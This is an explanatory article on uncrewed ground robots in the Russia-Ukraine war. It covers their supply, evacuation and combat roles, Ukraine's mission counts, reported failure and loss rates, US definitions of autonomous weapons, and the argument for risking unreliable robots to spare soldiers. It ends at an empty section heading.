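# Ground robots in the Ukraine war and the safety standards for autonomous battlefield robots

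## Remote control, autonomy, reliability and safety

An uncrewed ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no person aboard. A soldier may drive it remotely, onboard software may steer it, or the two may take turns. The French army deployed a remotely controlled vehicle, the Schneider Crocodile, in the First World War, but ground robots became everyday equipment only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine now has several thousand, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026). They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most carry supplies or bring back the wounded. A smaller number carry guns, and these raise the question of how safe a battlefield robot must be before an army uses it.

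### The machine and its operator

Most of the robots on either side look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. A typical one has a chassis with tracks or wheels, motors, batteries, several cameras, a radio or satellite terminal, and a cargo bed or gun mount on top. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a supply run by the Tarhan, a box on a chassis that carries nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition at about eight kilometres per hour. Other types carry up to 700 kilograms, and *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a car-sized machine that hauls 1.5 tons or three wounded soldiers. Some units convert old vehicles. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one battalion turned a BTR, a Soviet-designed armoured personnel carrier, into a remote-controlled bomb.

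Robots reach the Tarhan's unit unready for combat, so its technicians solder on extra communication modules, set up the connections, program the systems and test each vehicle. A remotely driven robot cannot move without a communications link. Ukrainian crews use Starlink satellite internet, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable or an airborne relay, depending on range, terrain and jamming (drowning out a signal so that the operator loses contact). Starlink resists jamming better than ordinary radio because it switches rapidly between high frequencies, but Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that it is "not impervious".

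The operator sits at a screen, often dozens of kilometres away, and steers using the robot's cameras. RBC-Ukraine found former medics, former artillerymen and wounded veterans among the operators. Steering by camera is harder than it looks. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that he once spent nearly forty minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of the robot's four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres, switched feeds and tried to work out the slope from four grainy pictures. Ukrainian operators also have limited bandwidth. A Starlink terminal often carries as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes for poor video.

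A flying drone gives the robot's operator some of the missing view. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that a drone always scouts the route ahead of an evacuation robot. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) describes watching a night delivery near Kupiansk. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove a robot nicknamed Dream while a crew at another command post flew a reconnaissance drone alongside it. The plan allowed two hours. Halfway there, Dream had to stop because a Russian combat drone had appeared. About an hour later, the crew at the control point watched on their screens as the cargo caught fire. Their commander thought mechanics could probably repair the vehicle. The night's other deliveries arrived.

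### The kill zone

Dream burned in what soldiers call the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. Reconnaissance drones and fixed cameras continuously send pictures to command posts, where soldiers search them for signs of a hideout, such as freshly turned earth in a garden, litter in an abandoned village or a little pile of wood in a yard. When they find one, they send strike drones. Many of these are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small and usually explosive aircraft that a pilot flies using the view from the drone's camera and can steer after a moving truck. Both armies work this way. A battalion commander in Khartiia, a formation of Ukraine's National Guard, told Indyukhova that trenches and ordinary shelters no longer protect anyone and that infantry on both sides now digs tunnels.

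Soldiers in a tunnel still need water, food and ammunition. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that drones quickly spot and destroy supply vehicles, and that carrying loads on foot is gruelling and dangerous. Mukhina mentions a soldier who walked for days under drone surveillance to fetch ammunition. Evacuation is no easier, because a pickup or fighting vehicle may have to stop dozens of metres short of a casualty, leaving other soldiers to carry the wounded person across open ground. Frontliner reports, without giving figures, that most combat casualties occur during this kind of movement.

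According to Rivero, Russian drones account for most of the Ukrainian ground robots destroyed. The robots' advantage is that they are small and carry no crew. Soldiers still bring a robot forward on a trailer, unload it hurriedly within reach of enemy aircraft, and come out to collect the cargo at the other end. The robot covers the stretch in between, where a crew would be exposed for longest.

### Driving autonomy and targeting autonomy

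Jamming gives both armies a reason to want robots that can operate without a link to an operator. Such a robot might be called "autonomous", but the word can mean either that a vehicle steers itself along a route (autonomous navigation) or that a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. A robot may have either ability without the other.

The clearest Ukrainian example of self-driving is an October 2026 run in which Khartiia's Lava Regiment sent a cargo robot down a 20-kilometre supply route in the Kharkiv sector. Software steered for 93% of the way and the operator for the remaining 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). A separate system had already travelled the route and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. During the run, the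 robot used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could still change the route or set the speed for each section. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator's role had changed from driver to dispatcher.

The 93% figure comes from one route that the crew had mapped in advance. *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* ("Over 90% of a combat route on AI"; InternetUA, 2026) gives Kopach's estimate for typical routes as 20–30%. On the October run, the operator took control just before dense vegetation. But the field is moving fast. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, December 2026) reports a much longer operation, which the robots' maker calls a world first.

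None of this concerns weapons, for which the US has the most developed vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The US terms don't bind Ukraine or Russia, but they are precise enough to classify the cases. They come from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive.

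A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. People often call this having a human "in the loop".

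An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This is usually called "out of the loop".

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets by itself but is designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This supervisory role is called being "on the loop".

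The distinction depends on the operator's role in selecting targets, not on how intelligent the machine is or how it drives. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover Lava's cargo robot even if software did all the driving.

Vatag, a heavy Ukrainian robot that its maker showed in Kyiv in September 2025, could combine autonomy in driving with different levels of autonomy in using its weapon. The maker advertises "autonomous behavioural decision-making", which could mean many things, and displayed the vehicle with a 25 mm cannon on a remote weapon station, the defence publisher Janes reported. A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance using a camera. If software steered Vatag along a track while a soldier aimed and fired the cannon, the driving would be autonomous and the weapon remotely operated. The driving could stay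 the same while the weapon became more autonomous. If software marked possible targets and kept the gun on the one the soldier picked, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. If software picked the targets and fired while a soldier watched and could stop it, Vatag would have an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Without the soldier, the autonomous weapon would be unsupervised.

The meaning of "specific target group" matters for ground robots in particular. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and excludes a general class of target, such as a model of tank. On that wording, a robot that guards a crossroads and fires by itself on any soldier who enters would be an autonomous weapon, even if a commander had chosen the crossroads. The Ukrainian robot that held an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025 instead had a remote operator, who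 received targeting data from a drone overhead when it spotted movement, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026).

Identical hardware can also fall on either side of the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an American attack drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its maker has described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on each attack, and used that way it is a semi-autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, go further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, based on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting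 and engaging targets. They are probably right about the engineering, but rules still need a line somewhere, and an observer cannot tell from a photograph or sales brochure alone which side of it an armed robot is on.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task under stated conditions for a stated time, so a percentage means little without those details. If a hypothetical robot has a 95% chance of getting through each kilometre, and each kilometre is an independent trial, its chance of finishing a 20-kilometre route is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance per kilometre would be higher on a dry road than in February mud, which wears out tracks and motors. Engineers also tend to separate breakdowns from losses to enemy fire, which they discuss as survivability. Reports from the front often don't separate the two.

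Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of unintended harm to people. US weapon safety rules also cover damage to equipment, property and the environment. Some risk will remain, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

Reliability and safety are separate properties of a ground robot. If a supply robot sinks into mud two kilometres short of a position, the soldiers there get no water that night and the unit may lose the vehicle. The robot is unreliable, but safe in the sense that it has hurt nobody. An armed robot whose cameras, motors and gun all work perfectly is still unsafe if it accurately shoots a farmer or a soldier who is trying to surrender, and better aim would make such a mistake more deadly. When the gun is remotely operated, the mistake is the operator's, who may be working from bad video. An autonomous gun can make the same mistake because its software selects the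 wrong target, and there may be nobody in a position to catch the error.

Reliability is a large part of safety when a robot evacuates a casualty, but mostly not when it carries supplies. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that evacuation from the Ukrainian front typically takes around three hours. If the robot bogs down on the way, the casualty may die.

US policy links reliability and safety for weapons. A US Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, jamming or an enemy decoy, so a stuck robot would count. But it defines minimising failures more narrowly, as reducing "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or things that nobody meant to attack, to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The directive adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible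 risk by never engaging targets.

### The question in two forms

People who expect armies to cut corners on autonomous robots may be predicting either of two things. The milder prediction is that armies will field robots that break down more often, or put bystanders at greater risk, than a regulator would allow for a delivery robot or a driverless car. The stronger prediction is that armies will field them without any standard, meaning no required level of performance, no test that a robot could fail, and no official who answers for the decision.

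Evidence for the milder prediction does not support the stronger one. An army that accepts a robot that completes half its supply runs may have set that figure deliberately, because the alternative is a truck with two people in it. Safety engineers also have a procedure for hazards, called risk acceptance, in which a named official decides to field a system despite a known remaining danger. That standard is low and perhaps bad, but it is still a standard. The US Department of Defense assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, which implies that some systems will fall short, though the passage gives no number.

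In US usage, "fielding" a weapon means putting it into operational use, even as a prototype, rather than testing or experimenting with it. At the Ukrainian front, the two are hard to separate. Lava's October run was both a trial of new software and a real supply mission. This may be a sensible way to learn with a cargo robot, since failure usually means a lost load. A gun that selects its own targets could be tried out in the same way, but that would endanger anyone in front of it.

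## What ground robots do in the war and how often they fail

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in the month of Lava's supply run, about one every 85 seconds. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) ("Robots pass 30,000 supply and evacuation missions in a month for the first time") gives the ministry's figure for each month of 2026 up to October. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) gives the November 2025 figure. October was the latest month available on 5 December, when Charter 97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026) ("Ukraine quadruples ground-robot missions at the front") repeated figures from Ars Technica, an American technology site.

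### Missions, units and orders

| Month | Missions | Units using ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 | 67 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 |
| February | 7,960 | – |
| March | 9,072 | 167 |
| April | 11,028 | – |
| May | 14,059 | 230 |
| June | 16,663 | – |
| July | 19,935 | – |
| August | 25,136 | – |
| September | 28,491 | – |
| October | 31,398 | – |

The unit counts for November and March come from the ministry. Those for January and May come from *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

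The growth between January and May came from more units starting to use robots, because the average unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. Missions then more than doubled again by October. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports robot companies and battalions in almost every Ukrainian brigade, which suggests that robots were still spreading to new units.

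Ukraine's young ground-robot industry delivered 15,000 robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of 50,000 for 2026. By July the state had contracted more than 22,000, Charter 97 reports. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) gives the same number for the year up to 20 August, so either contracting had slowed or nobody had updated the figure. The ministry describes it as nearly twice the total for 2025, which would put the 2025 contracts at a little over 11,000. The 15,000 robots delivered that year probably include some that units bought for themselves.

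Suppliers have also delivered fewer robots than the ministry has ordered. By mid-May the ministry had received just over 3,000 orders through DOT-Chain, a state purchasing marketplace, and suppliers had delivered just over 1,000 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026). Those numbers leave out direct purchases by units. Estimates of the fleet range from the several thousand that Noone reports to the "some 25,000 combat robots" in Euromaidan Press. Most of those 25,000 are unlikely to be armed, given the tasks the robots mostly do.

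### Supply, evacuation, minelaying and combat

In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, Bidochko reports. The remaining 3% or so presumably includes engineering work.

Supply robots carry modest loads over short distances. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) puts a typical load at 200 to 300 kilograms. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026. At the typical load, 300 tonnes would take 1,000 to 1,500 trips, or 13% to 20% of all the missions the ministry counted that month. A few well-equipped formations evidently did a large part of the work. By comparison, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited all of the army's ground robots with nearly 300 tonnes in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's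 *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October*.

This concentration is a reason to distrust sweeping claims about how much of the army's supplies robots now carry. In April 2026 an officer of the 3rd Army Corps told The Guardian that ground robots handled 90% of Ukrainian army logistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026). That is hard to believe for the whole army, though a figure like it is believable for the last few kilometres in particular units. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment reports that robots make up to 90% of its deliveries, and a colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave 70% for the 3rd Assault Brigade's front-line logistics. But two months after the 90% claim, Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the 108th Battalion, said that most brigades had no specialised ground-robot unit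 in working order. Heavy aerial drones also bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

Evacuations make up a much smaller share of robot missions than supply runs. The 7th Air Assault Corps completed more than 8,000 robot missions in 2026, of which just over 600, or between 7% and 8%, were evacuations, according to Ukrinform's *У 7-му корпусі ДШВ за рік виконали понад 8 тисяч місій* (2026) ("7th Corps carried out over 8,000 missions in a year"). Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a non-profit that supplies robots to the military, lists bringing back "both the wounded and the dead" among the robots' main functions, and the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now do all of its battlefield evacuations of both wounded and dead.

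It is harder to tell how many mines ground robots lay. Ukraine's National Guard reports laying 143,000 mines and other obstacles, moving almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuating 499 people. But Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) ("National Guard delivers 6,200 tonnes by drone and ground robot") gives these as joint totals for uncrewed aircraft and ground robots, so the ground robots' share is unclear.

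Combat use of ground robots draws media attention but appears to be rare. Tencore, which makes the Termit, one of the common Ukrainian models, has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, reports that co-founder Roman Tkachenko told Janes in July 2026 that "a very small number" were in combat roles, though the number of combat missions was growing each month. This is consistent with the 3rd Assault Brigade's figure of 2%.

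In the summer of 2025, however, Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an officer in the ground forces' department for uncrewed systems, put supply and evacuation together at only 47% of missions, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025). The mix may have changed a good deal within a year, or the ground forces may have been counting differently. One brigade's 2% combat share should not be taken as typical of the whole army. Applied to the whole army, that share would mean about 660 combat missions in October 2026 in addition to the 31,398 missions that the ministry counted.

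### How the ministry counts missions

Whether the ministry's count includes combat missions is a judgement, because the ministry has described the count in two ways. In its March release, it reported over 9,000 "combat and logistical missions". In later releases, including the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), it put the March count at 9,072 but described the missions as logistics and evacuation. UNITED24 Media included combat tasks when it reported the August figure, but the ministry's own August release did not. The narrower description is probably right, since it matches how units enter the data.

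A unit plans a supply or evacuation mission in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which soldiers also use to share maps and sightings. After the mission, staff of Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, check the result. DELTA then generates a report and awards points, which the unit can spend on drones, ground robots, jamming equipment and components in an online shop called Brave1 Market. By late August 2026 the military had used the scheme to order nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots.

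The ministry's count probably leaves out failed missions. According to Farrell, each successful mission is entered in DELTA and earns points, and the 7th Air Assault Corps likewise reported only its successful missions. If so, the mission in which the robot Dream burned near Kupiansk with its cargo aboard would not be in the total. The ministry's series doesn't include the number of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A rising count could mean that robots are becoming more dependable, but it could equally mean that crews are sending many more of them to make up for losses.

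The points may also affect the mission count. Units that used to deliver supplies without reporting it now have a reason to log every trip. Part of the rise from 2,900 missions in November to 7,511 in January may therefore be better record-keeping, particularly as the ministry expanded DELTA's reporting for ground robots at some point before its March release. Crews might also split one heavy load into two light trips or choose an easy route over a dangerous one, though both are guesses based on the incentives. Failed missions earn no points, so crews have little reason to report them.

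Inventing missions looks harder because someone outside the unit checks them. The checking apparently continues after publication. The ministry first gave July's total as 19,969, then 19,940, and by November 19,935. A cut this small is what one would expect if staff were removing duplicates and unproven runs. The monthly figures are therefore probably a fair count of completed supply and evacuation trips, but they are little use for estimating how often a robot that sets out arrives.

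### Russia's robots

Russia also uses ground robots, though on a much smaller scale than Ukraine, as far as outsiders can tell. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models, of which at least 20 have seen combat. The best known are the Depesha and the Kurier. The Lowy Institute reports that Russian units, like Ukrainian ones, use them mainly to replace trucks that drones would destroy, and that Russian use rose sharply in the winter of 2025. Russian developers are also working on robots that carry FPV drones forward and launch them.

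Russia publishes nothing comparable to Ukraine's monthly mission counts, so most of the numbers on Russian ground robots are Ukrainian claims about losses. Ukraine's General Staff added ground robots to its daily list of Russian losses on 3 May 2026, when it reported 1,306 destroyed since February 2022, including 12 in the previous day. By 23 November its total was 3,213, an average of just over nine a day since May. Ukraine also says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*), which conflicts with the General Staff's lower total for the whole war.

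Most likely, one tally counts hits and the other counts destroyed vehicles. A drone can hit a robot without wrecking it, a crew can repair a damaged robot and send it out again, and two pilots may both report the same strike. The General Staff does not separate supply robots from armed ones. Even an exact count of wrecks would not give a loss rate without the number of Russian missions. The tally could be rising because Ukrainian forces are getting better at finding and hitting the robots, or because Russia is using more of them. Ivan Kyrychevskyi, a weapons specialist serving in Ukraine's 413th Regiment, said in November 2025 that strikes on Russian ground robots had increased significantly, but that their small size made them hard to hit.

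### Failure rates and what they count

The worst failure rate quoted for Ukrainian ground robots, four in five, comes from one officer. A deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade, callsign Webster, said in a Kyiv Independent article about evacuating the wounded that the robots don't get to the positions four out of five times. Other writers changed the remark when they repeated it. The Lowy Institute attributed it to "one Ukrainian officer" and added "in some conditions". The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026) took its version from Ars Technica, which made the remark sound like a tally by attributing it to a battalion and applying it to "four out of five cases".

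Webster may well be right about the positions that the battalion serves. But the figure concerns arrival rather than destruction, so it would include a robot that got stuck and that soldiers recovered the next night, or one whose operator turned back because of a drone overhead.

At the other extreme is a ground-robot company in the 92nd Assault Brigade. According to a Small Wars Journal article, its commander, callsign Kharkiv, said in the summer of 2025 that the company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's error and one to an FPV drone. This is the best-defined of these figures because it includes the number of missions, but the sample is small. If each mission carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate would be about 0.4% to 11.5% per mission. The figure also counts only lost vehicles, so it would exclude a robot that returned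 without delivering its cargo.

Maksym Vasylchenko, Tencore's chief executive, said in late 2025 that one brigade working with the company reported losing two to five robots a day, according to Bidochko. The share lost depends on how many robots the brigade sent out. If it sent out 100 a day, it was losing 2% to 5% of them, and if it sent out 20, it was losing 10% to 25%. By the ministry's count, the 67 units using robots in November 2025 logged about 97 missions a day between them, or fewer than one and a half each. A brigade that lost two to five robots a day was either far busier than the average unit or running many missions that were never logged, probably failed ones.

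On active sectors of the front, ground robots usually survive only three or four missions, InternetUA reported in November 2026. If the risk is the same on every mission, the average number of missions before a loss is one divided by that risk, so a life of three or four missions means losing between a quarter and a third of the robots on each mission. Two losses in 60 would mean an average life of 30 missions. One unit used a single Termit for 18 sorties in a month, and it spent 88.5 hours on the move. Even if one robot in four were lost per mission, the chance of a robot surviving 18 missions would be about 1 in 180, so that Termit was almost certainly working somewhere quieter.

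Webster's 80% and Kharkiv's 3% should not be averaged, because they measure different things. Webster's figure is the share of attempts that did not arrive, while Kharkiv's is the share of missions that lost a vehicle. A robot may deliver its load and be destroyed on the way back, which counts as a loss but not a failed delivery. It may also get stuck, deliver nothing and be back in the workshop by morning, which counts as a failed delivery but not a loss. The figures also come from different brigades, years and terrain, and from people who chose what to tell a reporter. A proper average would need attempts, arrivals and losses for each unit over the same period, and would weight each unit by its number of attempts.

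The national totals make the worst figures, three or four missions per robot, very unlikely as averages for the whole front. Ukrainian units logged about 171,000 missions from January to October 2026. At that rate, they would have used up between 43,000 and 57,000 robots. All the robots delivered in 2025 and all those contracted by July 2026 come to about 37,000, and many of the contracted ones had not arrived. Direct purchases and repairs would narrow the gap.

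If robots fail four times in five and the logged missions are only the successes, October's 31,398 logged missions would imply about 157,000 attempts and 126,000 failures in one month. If even a tenth of those failures destroyed the robot, Ukraine would have lost more than 12,000 robots in October, over half the number it had contracted by July.

The high figures may still be accurate for the places they come from. Some rescues go worse than Webster's average. Ukrainian crews lost six robots trying to reach one soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought the soldier out. Losses probably range from a few percent of missions on a manageable route to a large majority on a bad one, and a robot's reliability seems to depend as much on the route as on the machine.

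### What stops a ground robot

Mines are the simplest cause of failure, since a tracked robot may set off mines that an aerial drone would fly over. A mine often immobilises a robot without destroying it, leaving it in the open where a drone can destroy it. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot called Bizon to fetch a casualty. It covered about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it and the operators briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

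Operators fear FPV drones most. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade, callsign El Greco, called them "the number-one threat" to ground robots. Drone pilots look for movement by day and for the heat of motors and batteries at night. Units avoid driving the robots in daylight, and for evacuations they try to arrange distractions, artillery and drone cover. Armour is of limited help because it adds weight, cost and heat. Ukraine has mostly chosen lighter robots and accepted that it will lose more of them. Crews cause some losses themselves by being predictable. Kushniarou has seen crews deliver supplies along the same route for half a year, long enough for Russian pilots to learn it.

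Terrain does a lot of damage to ground robots. They have to cross craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins, and a model that suits a town may be useless in dense woodland. Ukraine's black soil is especially bad after rain. In Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*, Nazar, who commands a ground-robot unit in the 108th Battalion, says it packs into the running gear until the wheels or tracks stop turning. On rough ground, an evacuation robot can also tip over with a casualty aboard, which operators told the Kyiv Independent they dread.

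Robots also simply break down. Nazar listed overheating electronics and weak components. Soldiers interviewed for *As UGV adoption soars* complained of antennas that shook loose, a radio control that stopped working whenever a friendly drone flew nearby, and a safety cut-off switch that the vehicle's own motion could trip. They criticized foreign-made machines especially harshly. Small faults keep robots out of service for a long time because spare parts are scarce. Olexiy Severin, finance director of the company that makes the Ravlyk robot, said the company replaces wheels at its own expense so that a repair takes a week rather than a month. An extra battery is harder to buy than a new robot because of the military permissions involved.

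The number of designs makes this worse. Nazar counted around 150 models in use, and soldiers told Euromaidan Press the number was closer to 200. A unit that relies on one or two makers can run out of parts after a Russian missile strike on the factory or a late shipment from China, but a unit that buys from many makers needs mechanics who understand a dozen different machines. The 93rd Brigade compromises by using only ten models and relies mostly on two of them.

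Lost connections have become a bigger problem as the kill zone has deepened. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, Bidochko notes, and supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres. An operator may need to hold the connection for hours, and a dropped video feed can strand the vehicle in a crater or on an exposed road. Since mid-2026, Russia has also used a dedicated system, Volna Kupol Garant, to flood the frequencies of Ukrainian Starlink terminals. Its main targets are drones flying far behind the front, but ground robots that use Starlink can also lose their connection. Euromaidan Press reports that a Ukrainian presidential adviser has said the robots' main limit is staying connected under jamming.

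Operator error also causes losses, and accounted for one of the two robots that Kharkiv's company lost. Severin said that pilots of FPV and bomber drones practise on simulators before flying real ones, but that ground-robot operators have nothing similar. Ukraine does have schools for ground-robot operators, and seven private ones had defence ministry certification by the middle of 2026. But experienced instructors are scarce, and best practice goes out of date in about six months.

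These causes contribute to one another, so separate percentages for each are suspect. If the Bizon's 12 hours cover the whole round trip, it averaged two kilometres an hour, against a typical top speed of up to 15. The longer a robot spends in mud, the more likely it is that a drone will find it, its battery will run down or its link will fail. If a loose connector strands a robot and an FPV drone then destroys it, the unit will probably report a loss to the drone, even though a better connector might have saved the robot.

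### Why robots that pass trials fail at the front

Nazar's main complaint is that many models do well in controlled trials and then fail on their first real mission. Bidochko similarly says that platforms that perform well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. Bad luck and salesmanship may explain some of these failures, but most result from the limits of what a trial can measure.

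The simplest reason is that sorties last longer than demonstrations. Suppose that a robot breaks down on average once every ten hours of driving, and that the risk is the same in each hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without breaking down is then e^(−t/10). It would get through a one-hour demonstration about 90% of the time, and so look dependable to an observer. On a five-hour sortie, roughly the average for the Termit that made 18 in a month, its chance falls to 61%. On one as long as the Bizon's, it is 30%. The real chances on long sorties are probably lower, because the risk rises as the electronics heat up and soil collects in the tracks.

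Front-line crews also drive a different machine from the one in the trial, because technicians like the Tarhan's usually modify robots first. Mykyta Puz, a technology liaison with the Azov Corps, says "basically every one" needs modifying before use. The robots come without Starlink, the army's standard way of controlling them at a distance, and many lack night-vision or thermal cameras. The 93rd Brigade goes further and fits all its models with a universal control board of its own design. Robots are often unusable without these changes, but the changes add wiring, heat and power demand that the maker may never have tested and that front-line mechanics have little time to test.

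A test range also has no enemy searching for the vehicle, jamming its link or laying fresh mines on its route back. The crew may be the maker's own staff, who know the robot's quirks, while a brigade new to robots may be guessing which model and route to choose. A trial could imitate some of these conditions with jammers, longer courses and novice drivers. Brave1 says it tests robots in conditions as close as possible to combat and passes soldiers' feedback to the makers. Better trials of this kind should catch the overheating and loose antennas, but they would help less against a Russian pilot who has learned the route.

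Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency did not announce its first tender for ground robots built to the defence ministry's technical specifications until 2026. Many of the robots now at the front are older than that tender, and the crews who drive them have done much of the testing.

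## The case for using unreliable robots to spare soldiers

Ukrainian crews keep sending robots that they know often fail because, as Bidochko (2026) explains in *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, a commander who holds the robot back has to send a driver, a medic or an infantryman through the same kill zone. People who make this argument admit the failures, but they object that critics compare the robot with a safe machine instead of with a person on the same route.

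A commander who turns down a supply robot still has to get water to the position that night, so if a civilian standard kept unreliable robots out of use, soldiers would go back to carrying the loads. Regulators can reject a delivery robot for city pavements with little harm, because a van can bring the parcel.

### Spending machines

Bidochko describes the Ukrainian approach as a reversal of the Soviet system of accounting for equipment and people. Most armies in the former Soviet Union inherited that system, which requires officers to register equipment, sign for it and investigate its loss, but treats people as replaceable. Ukraine now treats the robot as replaceable because the driver "cannot be reordered". This matters because an officer who expects an investigation over every lost vehicle will be slow to risk one.

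One soldier told CEPA, an American think tank, that their unit never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job. The unit also converted a Termit robot, nicknamed Mr. Hook, to retrieve broken-down robots, a job that would otherwise put people at risk. The core idea behind another recent deployment was that "robots do not bleed", according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. *Ground drones travel 56 km to evacuate two wounded Ukrainian soldiers* (Konyk, 2026) describes a 15-hour operation to evacuate two men of the 110th Mechanised Brigade. When a Russian landmine destroyed a robot on its way to them, the crew immediately sent another.

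This argument assumes that someone would otherwise have made the trip. That is usually a fair assumption for a wounded soldier or a position without water, but less so for a position the army could give up. If robots make a forward trench easier to supply, a commander may keep soldiers there who would otherwise have withdrawn, and those soldiers still have to get in and out. Bidochko notes that some have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to do so. Robots could therefore keep more people in danger even if they make each delivery safer.

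### Seven robots for one soldier

The best-known example of losing robots to spare soldiers is the 33-day rescue in which only the seventh robot succeeded. Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion called it Operation GVER and made it public in November 2025. The soldier was severely wounded and trapped in a Russian-occupied town, with a tourniquet keeping him alive. Four of the six lost robots belonged to neighbouring units, so those units also thought the rescue was worth risking robots.

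Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued* reports that on the seventh attempt, the robot hit an anti-personnel mine on the way in and kept going. It covered 64 kilometres in just under six hours, including 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel. On the way back, a Russian drone dropped explosives on the robot, but the soldier was lying in an armoured capsule and was not hurt further.

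Bidochko defends losing six vehicles to move one casualty, even though this looks like a disaster by the usual measures of attrition. The "platforms were expendable," Bidochko writes, and the person was not. Bidochko argues that the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly across the same ground. If even one of those teams had died, the army would have lost several people trying to save one.

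The rescue is good evidence of the resources Ukrainian units will commit to saving one soldier, but a poor guide to how often robot rescues work, because units publicise the ones that end well. In January 2026 the same medical battalion announced that a robot had helped bring out another soldier on the 11th attempt (Levytska, 2026, *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt*). A battalion would be much less likely to release a video about a soldier who died after the fifth or tenth attempt.

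### A worked example

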